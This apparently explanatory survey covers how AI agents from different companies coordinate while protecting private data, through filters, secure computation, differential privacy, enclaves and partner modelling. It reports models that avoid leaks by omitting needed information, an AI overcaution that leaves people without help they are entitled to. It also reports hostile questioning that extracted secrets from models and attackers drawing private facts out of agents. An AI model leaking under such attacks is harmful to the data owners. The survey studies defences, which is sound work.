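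| Model | Reasoning only: harm prevented / harmless success | Estimating the questioner's aims | Shared records and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31% / 69% | 89% / 57% | 87% / 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% / 66% | 97% / 53% | 90% / 70% |
| GPT-5 | 71% / 64% | 94% / 62% | 88% / 66% |

With reasoning only, Qwen3-32B stopped 31% of the harmful inferences, but 31% of the harmless ones also failed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, both figures were 34%. Neither model showed any sign of distinguishing harmful inferences from harmless ones, while GPT-5 did to some extent. The attacker started with a correct plan of whom to ask and what to ask them, so these leak rates are an upper limit.

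Voting worked best overall, but it requires the agents to pool their records. A supplier could arrange this among its own agents. If the haulier instead put one question to the supplier and the other to the factory, the two companies would first have to tell each other what outsiders had been asking them.

Facts also accumulate within one conversation. *CAMP* (Panjwani, 2026) proposes keeping a running score of the personal details revealed in a chat with an outside company's model. The score rises faster when details such as a name, a city, an employer and a salary appear together. When it passes a threshold, software replaces the real details throughout the conversation with invented ones, then restores the real ones in the model's reply. This works because the model can give financial advice without knowing the customer's real name, but it would not work for a supplier that needs a real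 delivery address.

### Filters and checkpoints

The most direct defence is to remove forbidden facts from messages before they are delivered. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a filter that does this and tested it on 120 scenarios. Leaks between agents and into their shared memory fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because the filter disrupted tasks in which agents legitimately needed to share data. That seems a reasonable trade-off, but the filter relied on the experts' list of permitted facts, which a company's filter would have to work out for every new partner and task.

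Li and colleagues divide the task of deciding what to share among several agents. In their main test, people in a meeting discuss a secret about a colleague along with ordinary business. The colleague then joins, and the model must summarise the meeting without revealing the secret. In the version that worked best for GPT-4o, one agent extracted the events, a second marked each as private or public, and a third wrote the summary from the marked list without seeing the transcript.

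| GPT-4o | Leaks the secret | Omits public information | Either error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 23.0% | 12.0% | 26.3% |
| One agent told to do all three steps | 2.0% | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| Three agents | 8.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |

The single agent that worked through all the steps kept the secret best, but it left out so much else that its summaries were the worst of the three. Dividing the work among agents gave a better balance between keeping the secret and including the rest. But the best arrangement differed between models, so a company could not simply copy this one.

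A fact may be safe with its first recipient and still end up in the wrong place. The factory might give the supplier's agent a gate code for the driver, and the supplier's system might forward the whole delivery note to an outside invoicing service. Wu, Delattre and Cao (2026), in *Judging Before Propagation*, therefore check the planned route of a fact before releasing it. They represent the task as a graph whose arrows show which agent will pass information to which. A fact may travel along a set of arrows P only if

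CI(⟨d, u, v, a, ρ⟩ | D(v)) = 1 for every arrow u → v in P

The five parameters of contextual integrity are the subject d, the sender u, the recipient v, the type of information a and the condition ρ. D(v) is what the recipient has already received, so the check also covers facts that are harmless separately but not together. CI is the verdict of a language model judge, where 1 means appropriate.

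The strict version withholds a fact if any later step would be inappropriate. A more flexible version releases the fact, then deletes it from messages at the point where it should go no further. Wu and colleagues tested both versions on 144 cases. In each case, four agents answered questions from shared and private records, and one or two of them were working for an attacker.

| Check | Unauthorised disclosures per run | Correct answers |
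|---|---|---|
| None | 15.84 | 81.0% |
| First release only, given what the recipient knows | 10.47 | 83.3% |
| Each transfer as it happens | 6.11 | 80.7% |
| Planned route, flexible version | 1.49 | 80.0% |
| Planned route, strict version | 0.62 | 77.9% |

These figures come from agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the judge, the strict version reduced correct answers from 81.0% to 62.2%. Much of the drop in correct answers under this defence therefore depends on how well the judge identifies what a task needs.

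The method also assumes that the plan is known in advance and stays fixed, and that one system can inspect every message. A company can meet these conditions for its own agents, but the factory cannot inspect what happens inside the supplier's system, partly because A2A is designed to hide it.

### Training for discretion

Developers could instead train models to judge disclosures well without outside checks. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PrivAct*, did this with small open models, using a reward that depends on L, the share of the listed secrets that a reply leaks, and H, how helpful it is on a scale from 0 to 1:

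- If nothing leaks: R = b₂ + (1 − b₂)H^β
- If anything leaks: R = −min(L^α + H^β + b₁, 1)

The constants b₁ and b₂ set the sizes of the penalty and the basic reward, while α is below 1 and β is above 1. Helpfulness earns a reward only if the reply leaks nothing. If the reply leaks anything, helpfulness increases the penalty, so the model cannot gain by leaking a little information to give a better answer. With one choice of constants, a trained Mistral-7B system leaked in 11.4% of replies, compared with 23.7% for Li and colleagues' checking agents on the same model. The two systems had almost equal helpfulness scores, at 86.3% and 86.9%.

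Tamber and colleagues object that language models generate the lists of secrets used in such training, although what counts as a privacy violation depends on what people think. They collected 3,516 human judgements of 1,350 pairs of messages, marking what each message leaked and what it left out. They then trained small models either with a separate reward model that had learned from these judgements or with a judge that could read people's comments on earlier replies to the same task.

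| Model | Leaks | Omits something needed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.5, told to protect privacy | 14.5% | 17.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 10.8% | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, told to protect privacy | 22.8% | 16.5% | 64.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, untrained | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| The same, trained with the reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
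| The same, trained with people's comments | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The researchers kept only scenarios in which an agent had already leaked something, so ordinary tasks should produce fewer leaks. The comparison between models is more informative. GPT-5.5 leaked less than Claude Opus 4.7 but left out more. Even with a privacy instruction, GPT-5.5 leaked something, left something out, or both in about three messages out of ten.

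### The price of caution

An agent that never says anything leaks nothing, so a low leak rate by itself is poor evidence of good judgement. Tamber and colleagues had to penalise very short replies during training to stop their models from learning to avoid leaks by saying little. Even so, the version trained with the reward model halved its leaks partly by withholding more. When they also told it to protect privacy, its leak rate fell to 18.1%, but it omitted something needed in 69.9% of its messages. OpenAI's o3 behaved similarly with Li and colleagues' checking agents. Of the six models tested, it had the best privacy result, protecting privacy in over 92% of cases, but the worst average helpfulness, at below 1.6 out of 3.

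Omissions can cause problems when two agents have to act together. An agent that doesn't mention its buyer's Saturday deadline may get a good price for parts that arrive on Monday. The other agent often cannot tell that anything is missing, so it has no reason to ask.

Better judgement would reduce both kinds of error. Several of the defences above reduced both, and the stronger models generally leaked and omitted less than the small ones. But some facts, such as the two price limits, are both necessary for the best plan and damaging to reveal. Even an agent with perfect judgement would have to choose between disclosing them and accepting a worse deal. Secure computation, added noise and trusted hardware are attempts to avoid that choice by letting agents use a fact without showing it to each other.

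## How much can agents coordinate without revealing their data?

Agents can often plan better when they pool what they know, but cryptographers have known since the 1980s that several parties can compute a joint answer without showing one another their inputs. In the standard example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without telling each other how much they have. Researchers disagree about whether such methods can replace disclosure in the tasks that agents actually share. The methods can do so with little computation when the question is as precise as "which days suit us both?". They are still far too slow for judging two companies' documents, and the practical alternatives require both sides to trust a piece of hardware and a model.

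### Three calendars and one call

A more modest way to limit disclosure is to leave each agent's data where it is and have the agents solve the problem through a series of small messages. Researchers call this kind of problem distributed constraint optimisation. Greenstadt, Pearce and colleagues (2005), in *Experimental analysis of privacy loss in DCOP algorithms*, define it by a set of variables, an agent that controls each variable, and a table of costs for every linked pair of variables. The agents look for the assignment A with the lowest total cost:

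F(A) = Σ fᵢⱼ(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here dᵢ is the value that A gives to variable xᵢ, fᵢⱼ is the cost of combining it with dⱼ, and the sum runs over all linked pairs. In meeting scheduling, each variable is the time that one agent enters for one meeting. If two agents enter different times for the same meeting, the cost is infinite. Each agent expresses its preferences as costs on links between its own variables, where no other agent can read them.

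Suppose the factory, its supplier and an installation firm need a short call. Each has privately rated three times from 0 (convenient) to 5 (very inconvenient):

| | 9:00 | 11:00 | 15:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installer | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Supplier | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Factory | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 8 |

An algorithm called DPOP can solve this with one message from each agent up a chain. The installer's agent sends its ratings to the supplier's agent, which adds its own and passes on the totals, 4, 3 and 8. The factory's agent adds its ratings, finds that 11:00 has the lowest total and announces that time.

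The supplier's agent now knows all the installer's ratings. The factory's agent has learned only sums, though it can infer from the 8 that both partners rated 15:00 at 3 or worse. The factory's own ratings never left its computer. Greenstadt and colleagues found the same inequality in experiments, where the agent at the top of the chain lost no privacy and the one at the bottom lost the most.

### Why scattered data can leak more

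In *Valuations of Possible States (VPS)*, Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues (2005) measured an agent's privacy by the possible preferences its partners cannot rule out. If an agent gives each of three times one of three ratings, it could have any of 27 lists of preferences. Each message may let a partner rule out some of these lists. The privacy loss is 0 if the partner can rule out none and 1 if only the true list remains.

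In one test, three agents scheduled two meetings. Each agent had a list to protect from two partners, so there were six possible disclosures. If one agent collects the other lists and announces a schedule, two of the six disclosures occur, an average privacy loss of one third. Two algorithms that kept the data distributed lost more privacy. In OptAPO, agents begin by sending their constraints to their neighbours in the network, and this step alone caused four disclosures, a loss of two thirds. In SynchBB, agents pass tentative schedules and their costs up and down a chain. Its loss was between 0.45 and 0.9 on five of the six measures tested.

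When agents negotiate a schedule among themselves, the cost returned for each tentative schedule reveals something about somebody's preferences. An agent that knows how the meetings are linked can write each cost as an equation and discard every list of preferences that does not fit. After enough rounds, few lists are left. A central agent receives each list once and tells the others only the result. Wallace and Freuder's *Constraint-based reasoning and privacy/efficiency tradeoffs in multi-agent problem solving* shows that agents can draw such inferences even from messages that contain no explicit private information. *Privacy Loss in Distributed Constraint Reasoning* (2006), by Maheswaran and colleagues, concludes that decentralisation does not protect privacy better unless the agents are also uncertain about the network of constraints.

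Greenstadt and colleagues found that two better algorithms, DPOP and Adopt, lost less than half as much privacy as centralisation on the study's main measure. Adopt benefits because its messages arrive at irregular times, so a recipient often cannot tell whose costs a total includes. When the researchers assumed that recipients could tell, Adopt's privacy loss in one scenario rose from 0.18 to 0.28, close to the 0.33 for centralisation. They also simulated a more determined snoop, which ran DPOP on every possible combination of preferences and kept those that would have produced the messages it saw. Against this snoop, DPOP protected privacy no better than centralisation, and sometimes worse.

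These averages don't show who learns the information, which a company might care about more. A central agent learns everything about everyone, while the distributed algorithms spread partial knowledge among the agents. In these tests, the central agent was itself a participant. If a neutral outsider collected the lists instead, the participants would learn only the outcome. Secure computation aims to achieve the same thing without the outsider.

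### Adding numbers that nobody shows

Suppose three suppliers can spare 12, 7 and 20 pallets. They want to know whether they can fill a large order together, but none wants to show its stock to a competitor. With secret sharing, each agent splits its number into three random-looking shares that add up to it. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 112 counts as 12. Each agent keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.

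| | Share for agent 1 | Share for agent 2 | Share for agent 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 holds 12 | 35 | 81 | 96 | 212 → 12 |
| Agent 2 holds 7 | 62 | 18 | 27 | 107 → 7 |
| Agent 3 holds 20 | 9 | 44 | 67 | 120 → 20 |
| Partial sum | 106 → 6 | 143 → 43 | 190 → 90 | 139 → 39 |

Each agent then adds the shares in its column and announces the partial sum. These sums, 6, 43 and 90, add up to 139, which counts as 39, the correct total. Agent 2 learns nothing about agent 1's stock from the share of 81, because the stock could still be any number from 0 to 99, depending on the other two shares. Agent 2 can subtract its own 7 from the total to find that the others have 32 pallets between them, but it cannot tell how these are divided.

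The protection fails when only two agents take part. If the suppliers with 12 and 7 pallets compute their total of 19, each can subtract its own number to find the other's. No encryption can prevent this, because the total and one input determine the other. Similarly, if two of three suppliers pool their numbers, they can work out the third's.

Two agents can reveal less by computing a less detailed result. If the factory and the supplier compute only whether their total is at least 15 pallets, the supplier, which has 12, learns only whether the factory has at least 3. They also need a method that protects privacy between two agents. *Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making* (2014) tested a meeting scheduler that relied on a majority of the agents not conspiring. It could not guarantee any privacy when only two agents were involved, as with the factory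 and the supplier.

### From sums to whole programs

Secure multi-party computation extends this idea from addition to any calculation of fixed size. The parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn nothing beyond its output. Multiplication takes an extra step, since the parties cannot simply multiply their shares. To multiply hidden numbers x and y, they first obtain shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c. They reveal d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random to anyone who does not know a and b. Then:

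xy = c + db + ea + de

Each party can compute its share of the right-hand side by itself, because d and e are now public. Addition and multiplication are enough to build any other calculation.

To find a common delivery day, each agent marks the days from Monday to Friday with 1 if it is free and 0 if it is not. The factory has (0, 1, 0, 1, 1) and the supplier has (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). Multiplying the entries for each day gives (0, 1, 0, 1, 0), so Tuesday and Thursday work. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes garbled circuits, a method that lets two parties do such a calculation without revealing their inputs. One company encrypts a table for each step of the calculation. The other obtains the keys that match its own input through an exchange that hides which keys it took, then works through the encrypted tables to get the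 result. The amount of computation grows with the number of steps, and a five-day calendar needs very few.

Computing time rises quickly for larger programs. *Federated Inference* (2026) timed small neural networks, and in the fastest case the calculation took 72 milliseconds with two parties and 158 with four, excluding network delay. A large language model performs billions of multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a system called PUMA was the first to run a model with 7 billion parameters in this way, and it needed about five minutes per token. At that rate, a 50-token reply would take more than four hours. Most other tests stop at models about the size of BERT, a much smaller model from 2018.

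Newer systems run more of the computation on graphics processors and prepare random numbers in advance. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) made one of the fastest designs 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast, which is still a small gain next to a gap of several orders of magnitude. The design also requires two servers that follow the procedure and do not conspire. Homomorphic encryption needs only one server, which computes on encrypted data it cannot read. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it to run all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor, in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*.

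Agents can often keep the secure calculation small. The factory's model could read the factory's own files unencrypted, reduce them to five ones and zeros, and give only those to the secure calculation. This fails when the comparison requires understanding what the entries mean. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, give the example of two banks that want to know which types of fraud appear on both their lists. One has recorded a "shell company routing funds" and the other a "front business with pass-through transfers". An exact comparison finds no match, although both entries describe much the same scheme. The banks could first agree on standard categories, but they would have to foresee which types of fraud they will find.

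### Adding noise to the answer

Secure computation hides the inputs but delivers an exact answer, which may reveal too much. Differential privacy limits what an answer can reveal about any single record. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of results S:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.5, changing one record can make a result at most 1.65 times as likely. A common way to achieve this is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The scale of the noise is sensitivity/ε, where the sensitivity is the most that one record can change the answer. One record changes a count by at most 1, so ε = 0.5 gives a scale of 1/0.5 = 2. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 times the scale, or about 2.8.

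Suppose the supplier adds this noise to the number of free lorries it reports, so that nobody can tell whether a particular customer has cancelled. If 400 lorries are free across the country, an error of 3 hardly matters. If exactly one is free on Thursday, the noisy figure falls below one half with probability ½ × e^(−0.5/2), or 39%, and the factory wrongly concludes that no lorry is coming. If none is free, the factory is just as likely to expect one by mistake. Noise can therefore ruin a joint plan that depends on a small number or on a single yes or no.

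Differential privacy is even less useful for hiding a price limit. If the limit could lie anywhere between €0 and €2,000, the sensitivity is €2,000, and at ε = 0.5 the noise needs a scale of €4,000. Asking repeatedly and averaging the answers reduces the error but weakens the privacy protection. Ten answers at ε = 0.5 have a combined ε of 5, so a given set of answers can be up to 148 times as likely under one limit as under another.

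Federated learning lets several owners train one model without collecting their records in one place. Each owner trains a copy on its own data and sends only the changes to the model's parameters, which a coordinator averages. Rival hauliers could use it to build a shared model that predicts delays. The changes can still reveal something about the training records, so developers often combine the method with secret sharing or added noise. To arrange Thursday's delivery, the agents would still have to use current private facts that the trained model doesn't contain, such as that the factory runs out of parts on Saturday.

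### A sealed computer for both agents

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted and blocks all other software on the machine, including the operating system. The factory and the supplier could send their secrets to a program in an enclave, and even the owner of the computer could not read them. To prove which program is running, the hardware produces an attestation, which Duddu and He write as:

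σ = Sign(Hash(Code), nonce)

Hash(Code) is a short fingerprint of the program, and the nonce is a random number that the factory has just chosen, which prevents anyone from reusing an old attestation. The signature comes from a secret key inside the processor. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches the program both companies approved, the factory can send its data. Programs run less than 7% slower in an enclave, which is negligible compared with the slowdown from cryptography. But both companies have to trust the manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia. They also have to guard against side channels, which are clues such as timing or power use that let an attacker infer what a protected program is doing.

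Shumailov and colleagues propose running a language model in such an environment as the neutral outsider. Both sides agree on a model, a prompt, the form of the inputs and the permitted outputs. For instance, two research groups could submit descriptions of their current projects and receive only a yes or no on whether they are competing. The environment has to stop the model from sending anything but the permitted answer and erase everything afterwards.

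The model also has to give the right answer, and it can't guarantee this the way cryptography can for a defined function. The researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash whether proposed colourings of a thousand small graphs gave every pair of linked points different colours. It was correct only 35% of the time. It more often wrote correct code for the check, so they suggest leaving precise calculations to ordinary programs. That model is now old, but their suggestion still makes sense because code gives the same answer every time.

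*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies enclaves to bargaining. An inventor cannot sell an idea without describing it, but a buyer who has heard the description no longer needs to pay. Without an enclave, the inventor in the paper's model therefore reveals nothing and no sale takes place. Inside an enclave, the two agents can discuss the whole invention. If they agree, the program releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise it deletes everything, whereas a human negotiator could not forget the idea. The agents split the gain from the sale equally, so an inventor who could earn a fraction α of the invention's value without the buyer receives (1 + α)/2 of that value. With α = 0.4, that is 70%.

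An enclave can fail, so the proposal limits the value it should protect. The parties can divide a secret among enclaves from different providers, so that k of them must conspire to steal it. If each breach has a probability p of detection and a provider that is caught loses C, theft does not pay as long as the secret is worth no more than:

kC × (1 − q)/q, where q = (1 − p)ᵏ

Here q is the chance that nobody notices any of the k breaches. With p = 0.5 and C = €1 million, one enclave can protect a secret worth €1 million, and three can protect one worth €21 million. The result depends heavily on p, which is hard to estimate for an attack that nobody has yet discovered. It also depends heavily on the breaches being independent, which they would not be if several providers' processors shared a flaw.

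### Two tests from 2026

Duddu and He built a working version of the trusted-model idea on Intel and Nvidia hardware. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions about a private document, found categories that several private sets had in common, and searched a private database. Running a model in an enclave did not by itself keep the data private, because the model could still include secrets in its answers. When asked hostile questions, the models revealed sensitive items word for word in 49% to 100% of answers, depending on the model and the task.

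Extra training made the models resist hostile questions, and a second model checked each answer and rewrote any that revealed private data. With both defences added, word-for-word leaks under attack fell to 4% or less. Accuracy mostly stayed close to the original, although one model's score for finding common categories fell from 0.78 to 0.64 out of 1. An answer about a document took 2 to 3 seconds, the check about 9 more, and a rewrite another 29, which is slow for a chat but fast enough to arrange a delivery.

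The leak rates probably understate the danger. The researchers used software to mark names, places, dates, email addresses and telephone numbers as sensitive, and counted a leak only if one of these was revealed. Revealing that the supplier's warehouse is full would not count. To detect paraphrased leaks, they used Qwen3-8B, the same model that had checked the answers before release, so it may have missed the same leaks both times. They also did not test most side-channel attacks.

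Agents must also be willing to disclose information when their environment is safe. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models each act as an inventor's agent while a buyer's agent asked about the invention. They varied what the inventor's agent knew about its surroundings and had another model score how much it disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the inventor's agent was told | Average disclosure |
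|---|---|
| There is no enclave | 0.30 |
| The conversation is in an enclave | 0.45 |
| The same, and an attestation check succeeds | 0.47 |
| The same, and an attestation check fails | 0.09 |

A failed check made every model more cautious, but a successful one had little effect on average because the models reacted in opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its disclosure from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o disclosed much less than it had in response to the claim alone. Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models recognise signs of danger but cannot reliably confirm safety.

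The experiment had no real enclave, and the check was a simulated tool that returned "true" or "false". Disclosure is also an imperfect measure of whether an agent believes it is safe, since some models may be discreet in any setting. Still, the result matters for the NDAI proposal, whose benefits depend on the inventor's agent revealing the idea. Companies could take part of the decision away from the model by having ordinary software verify a signature and, only if the check succeeds, load the secret with an instruction that the agent may now discuss it.

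### What every method leaves open

**The outcome reveals something about the private data.** If a secure program sets the price halfway between the two limits and returns €900, the factory can double that figure, subtract its own limit of €1,000 and find the supplier's limit of €800. A program that returned only whether a deal is possible would reveal less. But the supplier's agent could run it repeatedly with different invented limits, and ten answers would be enough to find the factory's limit if it is a whole number of euros below 1,024. Similarly, if a program returns Tuesday as the earliest day both are free, a supplier that was free on Monday learns that the factory was not.

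Encryption hides inputs without checking whether they are true, so both sides can still gain by misstating their price limits. An enclave can help where evidence exists. Duddu and He mention a system called πCreds, in which a model inside an enclave draws conclusions from documents whose origin it can verify. The supplier could similarly prove that its haulier's schedule shows a free lorry, but it could not prove the lowest price it would accept, because no document records that.

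Finally, the parties have to decide what to compute. Shumailov and colleagues require them to agree on the function, the model, the prompt and the limits on inputs and outputs before anyone submits data. One sentence is enough to specify the search for a common free day. To compute a price, the companies must choose how to divide the gain, so they still have to bargain over what is fair. They also need to know in advance which facts matter. If the lorry needs a ramp and the agreed program has no field for ramps, the agents can keep their data private and still agree on a delivery that cannot be made.

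### Measurements that would settle the question

An experiment could give the same joint tasks to agents under several conditions: full pooling, ordinary messages, secure computation, an enclave and no communication at all. The tasks should range from calendars to contracts in free text, and the agents should come from different developers. Two results would matter most. One is the value of the joint plan as a share of what full pooling achieves. The other is how much the partner learns beyond what the outcome makes unavoidable:

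Extra leak = H(X | outcome, own input) − H(X | everything the partner saw)

H is the partner's remaining uncertainty about the secret X, in bits. A perfectly secure calculation has an extra leak of zero, even if the outcome itself reveals something about X. Researchers would have to report what the outcome unavoidably reveals separately, and test against attackers at least as thorough as the one that replayed every possible input to DPOP. They would also have to let agents lie and meet repeatedly, since a method that works once with honest inputs may fail when agents lie or meet again.

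If private methods kept nearly all the value of pooling data, confidentiality would be mainly an engineering problem. A large remaining gap on free-text tasks would support the view that agents have to share their data. The tests so far measure either privacy or the quality of joint plans, but not both. Duddu and He measured leaks and accuracy, but not how well parties with different goals plan together. Yao and colleagues measured the quality of joint plans and found that telling a pair of models about both sides' projects improved their results only slightly. For that pair, even perfect secure computation could have added little unless the models also became better at using the information.

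## Can one agent work out what another intends?

An agent can sometimes learn what its partner wants without being told. If a supplier's agent keeps proposing Tuesday for a delivery, the buyer's agent can guess that Tuesday suits the supplier without seeing its calendar. Agents that could do this reliably would need fewer conventions, disclosures and rules. Statistical methods can infer a partner's plans in simple games, but the same behaviour often fits several explanations, and language models don't always act on what they have inferred. Some researchers therefore propose letting agents read each other's programs or exchange commitments instead.

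### A list of possible partners

The field of ad hoc teamwork studies agents that must cooperate with partners they have never trained or planned with. Davidson and colleagues trace it to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken and a formal definition by Peter Stone and colleagues in 2010. A common method gives the agent a list of partner types, with a description of how each type behaves. The agent starts with a probability for each type, often the same for all, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it watches its partner. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) calls this the dominant approach to inferring types. In symbols:

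P(type | actions) ∝ P(type) × P(actions | type)

Suppose the supplier's agent is equally likely to yield on the delivery day or insist on Tuesday. An agent that will yield has a 0.8 probability of asking which day the factory prefers, and one that will insist has a 0.4 probability of asking. If the supplier's agent asks, the odds that it will yield become 0.8 to 0.4, or 2 to 1.

The buyer's agent can use these odds to choose. As before, the factory gets 3 points for a Thursday delivery, 2 for a Tuesday delivery and nothing if the agents pick different days. If q is the probability that the supplier's agent yields, holding out for Thursday is worth 3q points on average and giving way is worth 2(1 − q). At odds of 2 to 1, q is 2/3, so holding out is worth 2 points and giving way only 0.67. Suppose the supplier's agent then names a day instead of asking. A yielding agent does this with probability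 0.2 and an insisting one with probability 0.6, so the odds fall to 2 to 3 and both choices are worth 1.2 points.

This method can go badly wrong if the true type is not on the list, because Bayes' rule only moves probability between the listed types. Suppose the supplier's agent routinely asks about preferences, whatever it intends to do. The buyer's agent doubles its estimate of the odds that the supplier's agent will yield after each question, so it reaches 32 to 1 after five questions, even though they revealed nothing about what the supplier's agent intends.

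To notice the mistake, the buyer's agent would have to check how well the type it favours explains the evidence, not just whether that type fits better than the others. A yielding agent asks 80% of the time, so the chance of it asking twenty times in a row is only about 1%. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) pointed out that the earlier work it reviewed had not examined the effects of wrong types or how to detect them.

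Partner types can also differ in how deeply they reason about others. Suppose last week the lorry came on Tuesday but the loading bay was ready on Thursday. An agent of depth 0 ignores its partner and repeats its own choice. An agent of depth 1 expects its partner to repeat, so it switches to the partner's day. An agent of depth 2 expects its partner to switch, so it repeats. An agent of depth 1 succeeds with a partner of depth 0 or 2, but two agents of depth 1 both switch and miss each other again. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) concludes that an agent should estimate its partner's depth and adjust its own, because deeper reasoning does not help by itself.

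### Goals and mistakes can look the same

Predicting what a partner will do is easier than finding out what it wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove a limit on the second task in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), which they presented at a conference in 2018. They treat behaviour as the product of a goal and a planner, meaning the process that turns the goal into actions. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many pairs of goal and planner produce exactly the same behaviour. If the supplier's agent always books Tuesday, for example, at least three explanations fit:

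| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Prefers Tuesday | Chooses what best serves its goal |
| Prefers Thursday | Chooses what worst serves its goal |
| No preference | Follows a fixed rule to book Tuesday |

More observations do not rule out these odd explanations, because an observer can build them for any behaviour, however varied. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. Any pair of goal and planner must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it cannot be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. The odd explanations are about that simple, because each adds only a few lines to the description, such as "and it wants whatever this achieves", while the true explanation may well be more complicated.

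The reply is that agents can usually coordinate without knowing each other's goals. All three explanations predict a lorry on Tuesday, so the buyer's agent can prepare the loading bay without choosing between them. When it does need to know the goal, a modest assumption may be enough, such as that the supplier's agent serves the supplier and rarely makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that assumptions can identify the goal, but argue that those assumptions cannot come from the observations alone.

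The choice of assumption matters more when circumstances change. If the factory offers €50 extra for Thursday, an agent with a mild preference for Tuesday may accept, but one that follows a fixed rule will not. The buyer's agent could not tell which response to expect if it had seen only Tuesday bookings at the usual price. Agents from different developers are also more likely to violate each other's assumptions. In the Cat & Dog game, two models each treated their own reading of the light bulb as the natural one.

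### Answering a question and acting on the answer

In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict others' behaviour by attributing beliefs and intentions to them. Many tests of language models measure it with questions about a story, such as where a character will look for a lost object. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes literal theory of mind, predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, adapting one's own behaviour to others. The paper measures functional theory of mind by regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best possible response to its partner.

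The clearest example is 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time. Yet its regret was 0.97 points per round, close to the 1 point expected from random moves. Acting on its own predictions would have cut its regret to 0.05. Mixtral, the best language model in this first test, had a regret of 0.54 points per round. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the example is more useful for illustrating the difference between predicting a move and acting on the prediction than for describing current systems.

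Small models also show a gap between recognising mental states and predicting behaviour in ordinary question answering. In Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Llama 3.1 8B recognised what a character knew or believed in 99.4% of cases but predicted the character's behaviour in only 28.9%. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. When the prompt included a reminder of the character's mental state, the behaviour score rose to 63.2%. The model therefore failed at least partly because it did not apply what it could already recognise.

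*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same gap in physical tasks. It places agents in a simulated house where each has private information and can send only a limited number of messages. For example, one agent may have to open a fridge and make sure that a teammate elsewhere knows it is open. The researchers score whether the agents complete the task and then ask each agent what its teammates know.

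The main result of *EnactToM* is that none of seven models completed any hard task in all three attempts, although the models answered 45.0% of the questions about beliefs correctly. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the task measure requires success in all three attempts, while the 45.0% is an average over single attempts. Averaged the same way, task success was about 5%. More importantly, the researchers produced the hard tasks with a generator seeded mostly with tasks that leading models had failed. On the standard tasks, the seven models averaged about 19% on both measures, and Gemini-Pro completed 39.2% of tasks while answering only 27.5% of the questions correctly. *EnactToM* is better evidence that task success and accuracy about beliefs can differ than that current models generally know more than they use.

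### Predicting a partner during a task

Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, come closest to testing both abilities with unfamiliar partners. Their agents play a cooking game with partners that each favour certain jobs, such as chopping or washing up. The researchers' agent, BayesBeliefAgent, keeps a probability for each job its partner might be doing and updates it by Bayes' rule. If the partner does something very unlikely under a confident and stable estimate, the agent interrupts its work and asks a language model for a new plan.

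The comparison agent, ProAgent, also plans with a language model but does not interrupt its work in this way. These are the results in an open kitchen:

| | BayesBeliefAgent | ProAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the partner's job correctly | 79% | 78% |
| Did unsuitable work despite a correct estimate | 20% | 41% |
| Both agents did the same job | 15% | 30% |

In this kitchen, BayesBeliefAgent earned more than twice as much as ProAgent with two of the three groups of partners, and slightly less with the third. The two agents understood their partners about equally well, so the difference came from how they used that understanding. In a layout where neither cook could finish a dish without the other, both agents earned almost nothing.

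The researchers also wrote the list of possible jobs by hand, so the method cannot identify a job they left out. Because the agent cannot see its partner's controls, it estimates how likely each action is from what it would do itself in that job. This should work less well with a partner whose developer made different choices.

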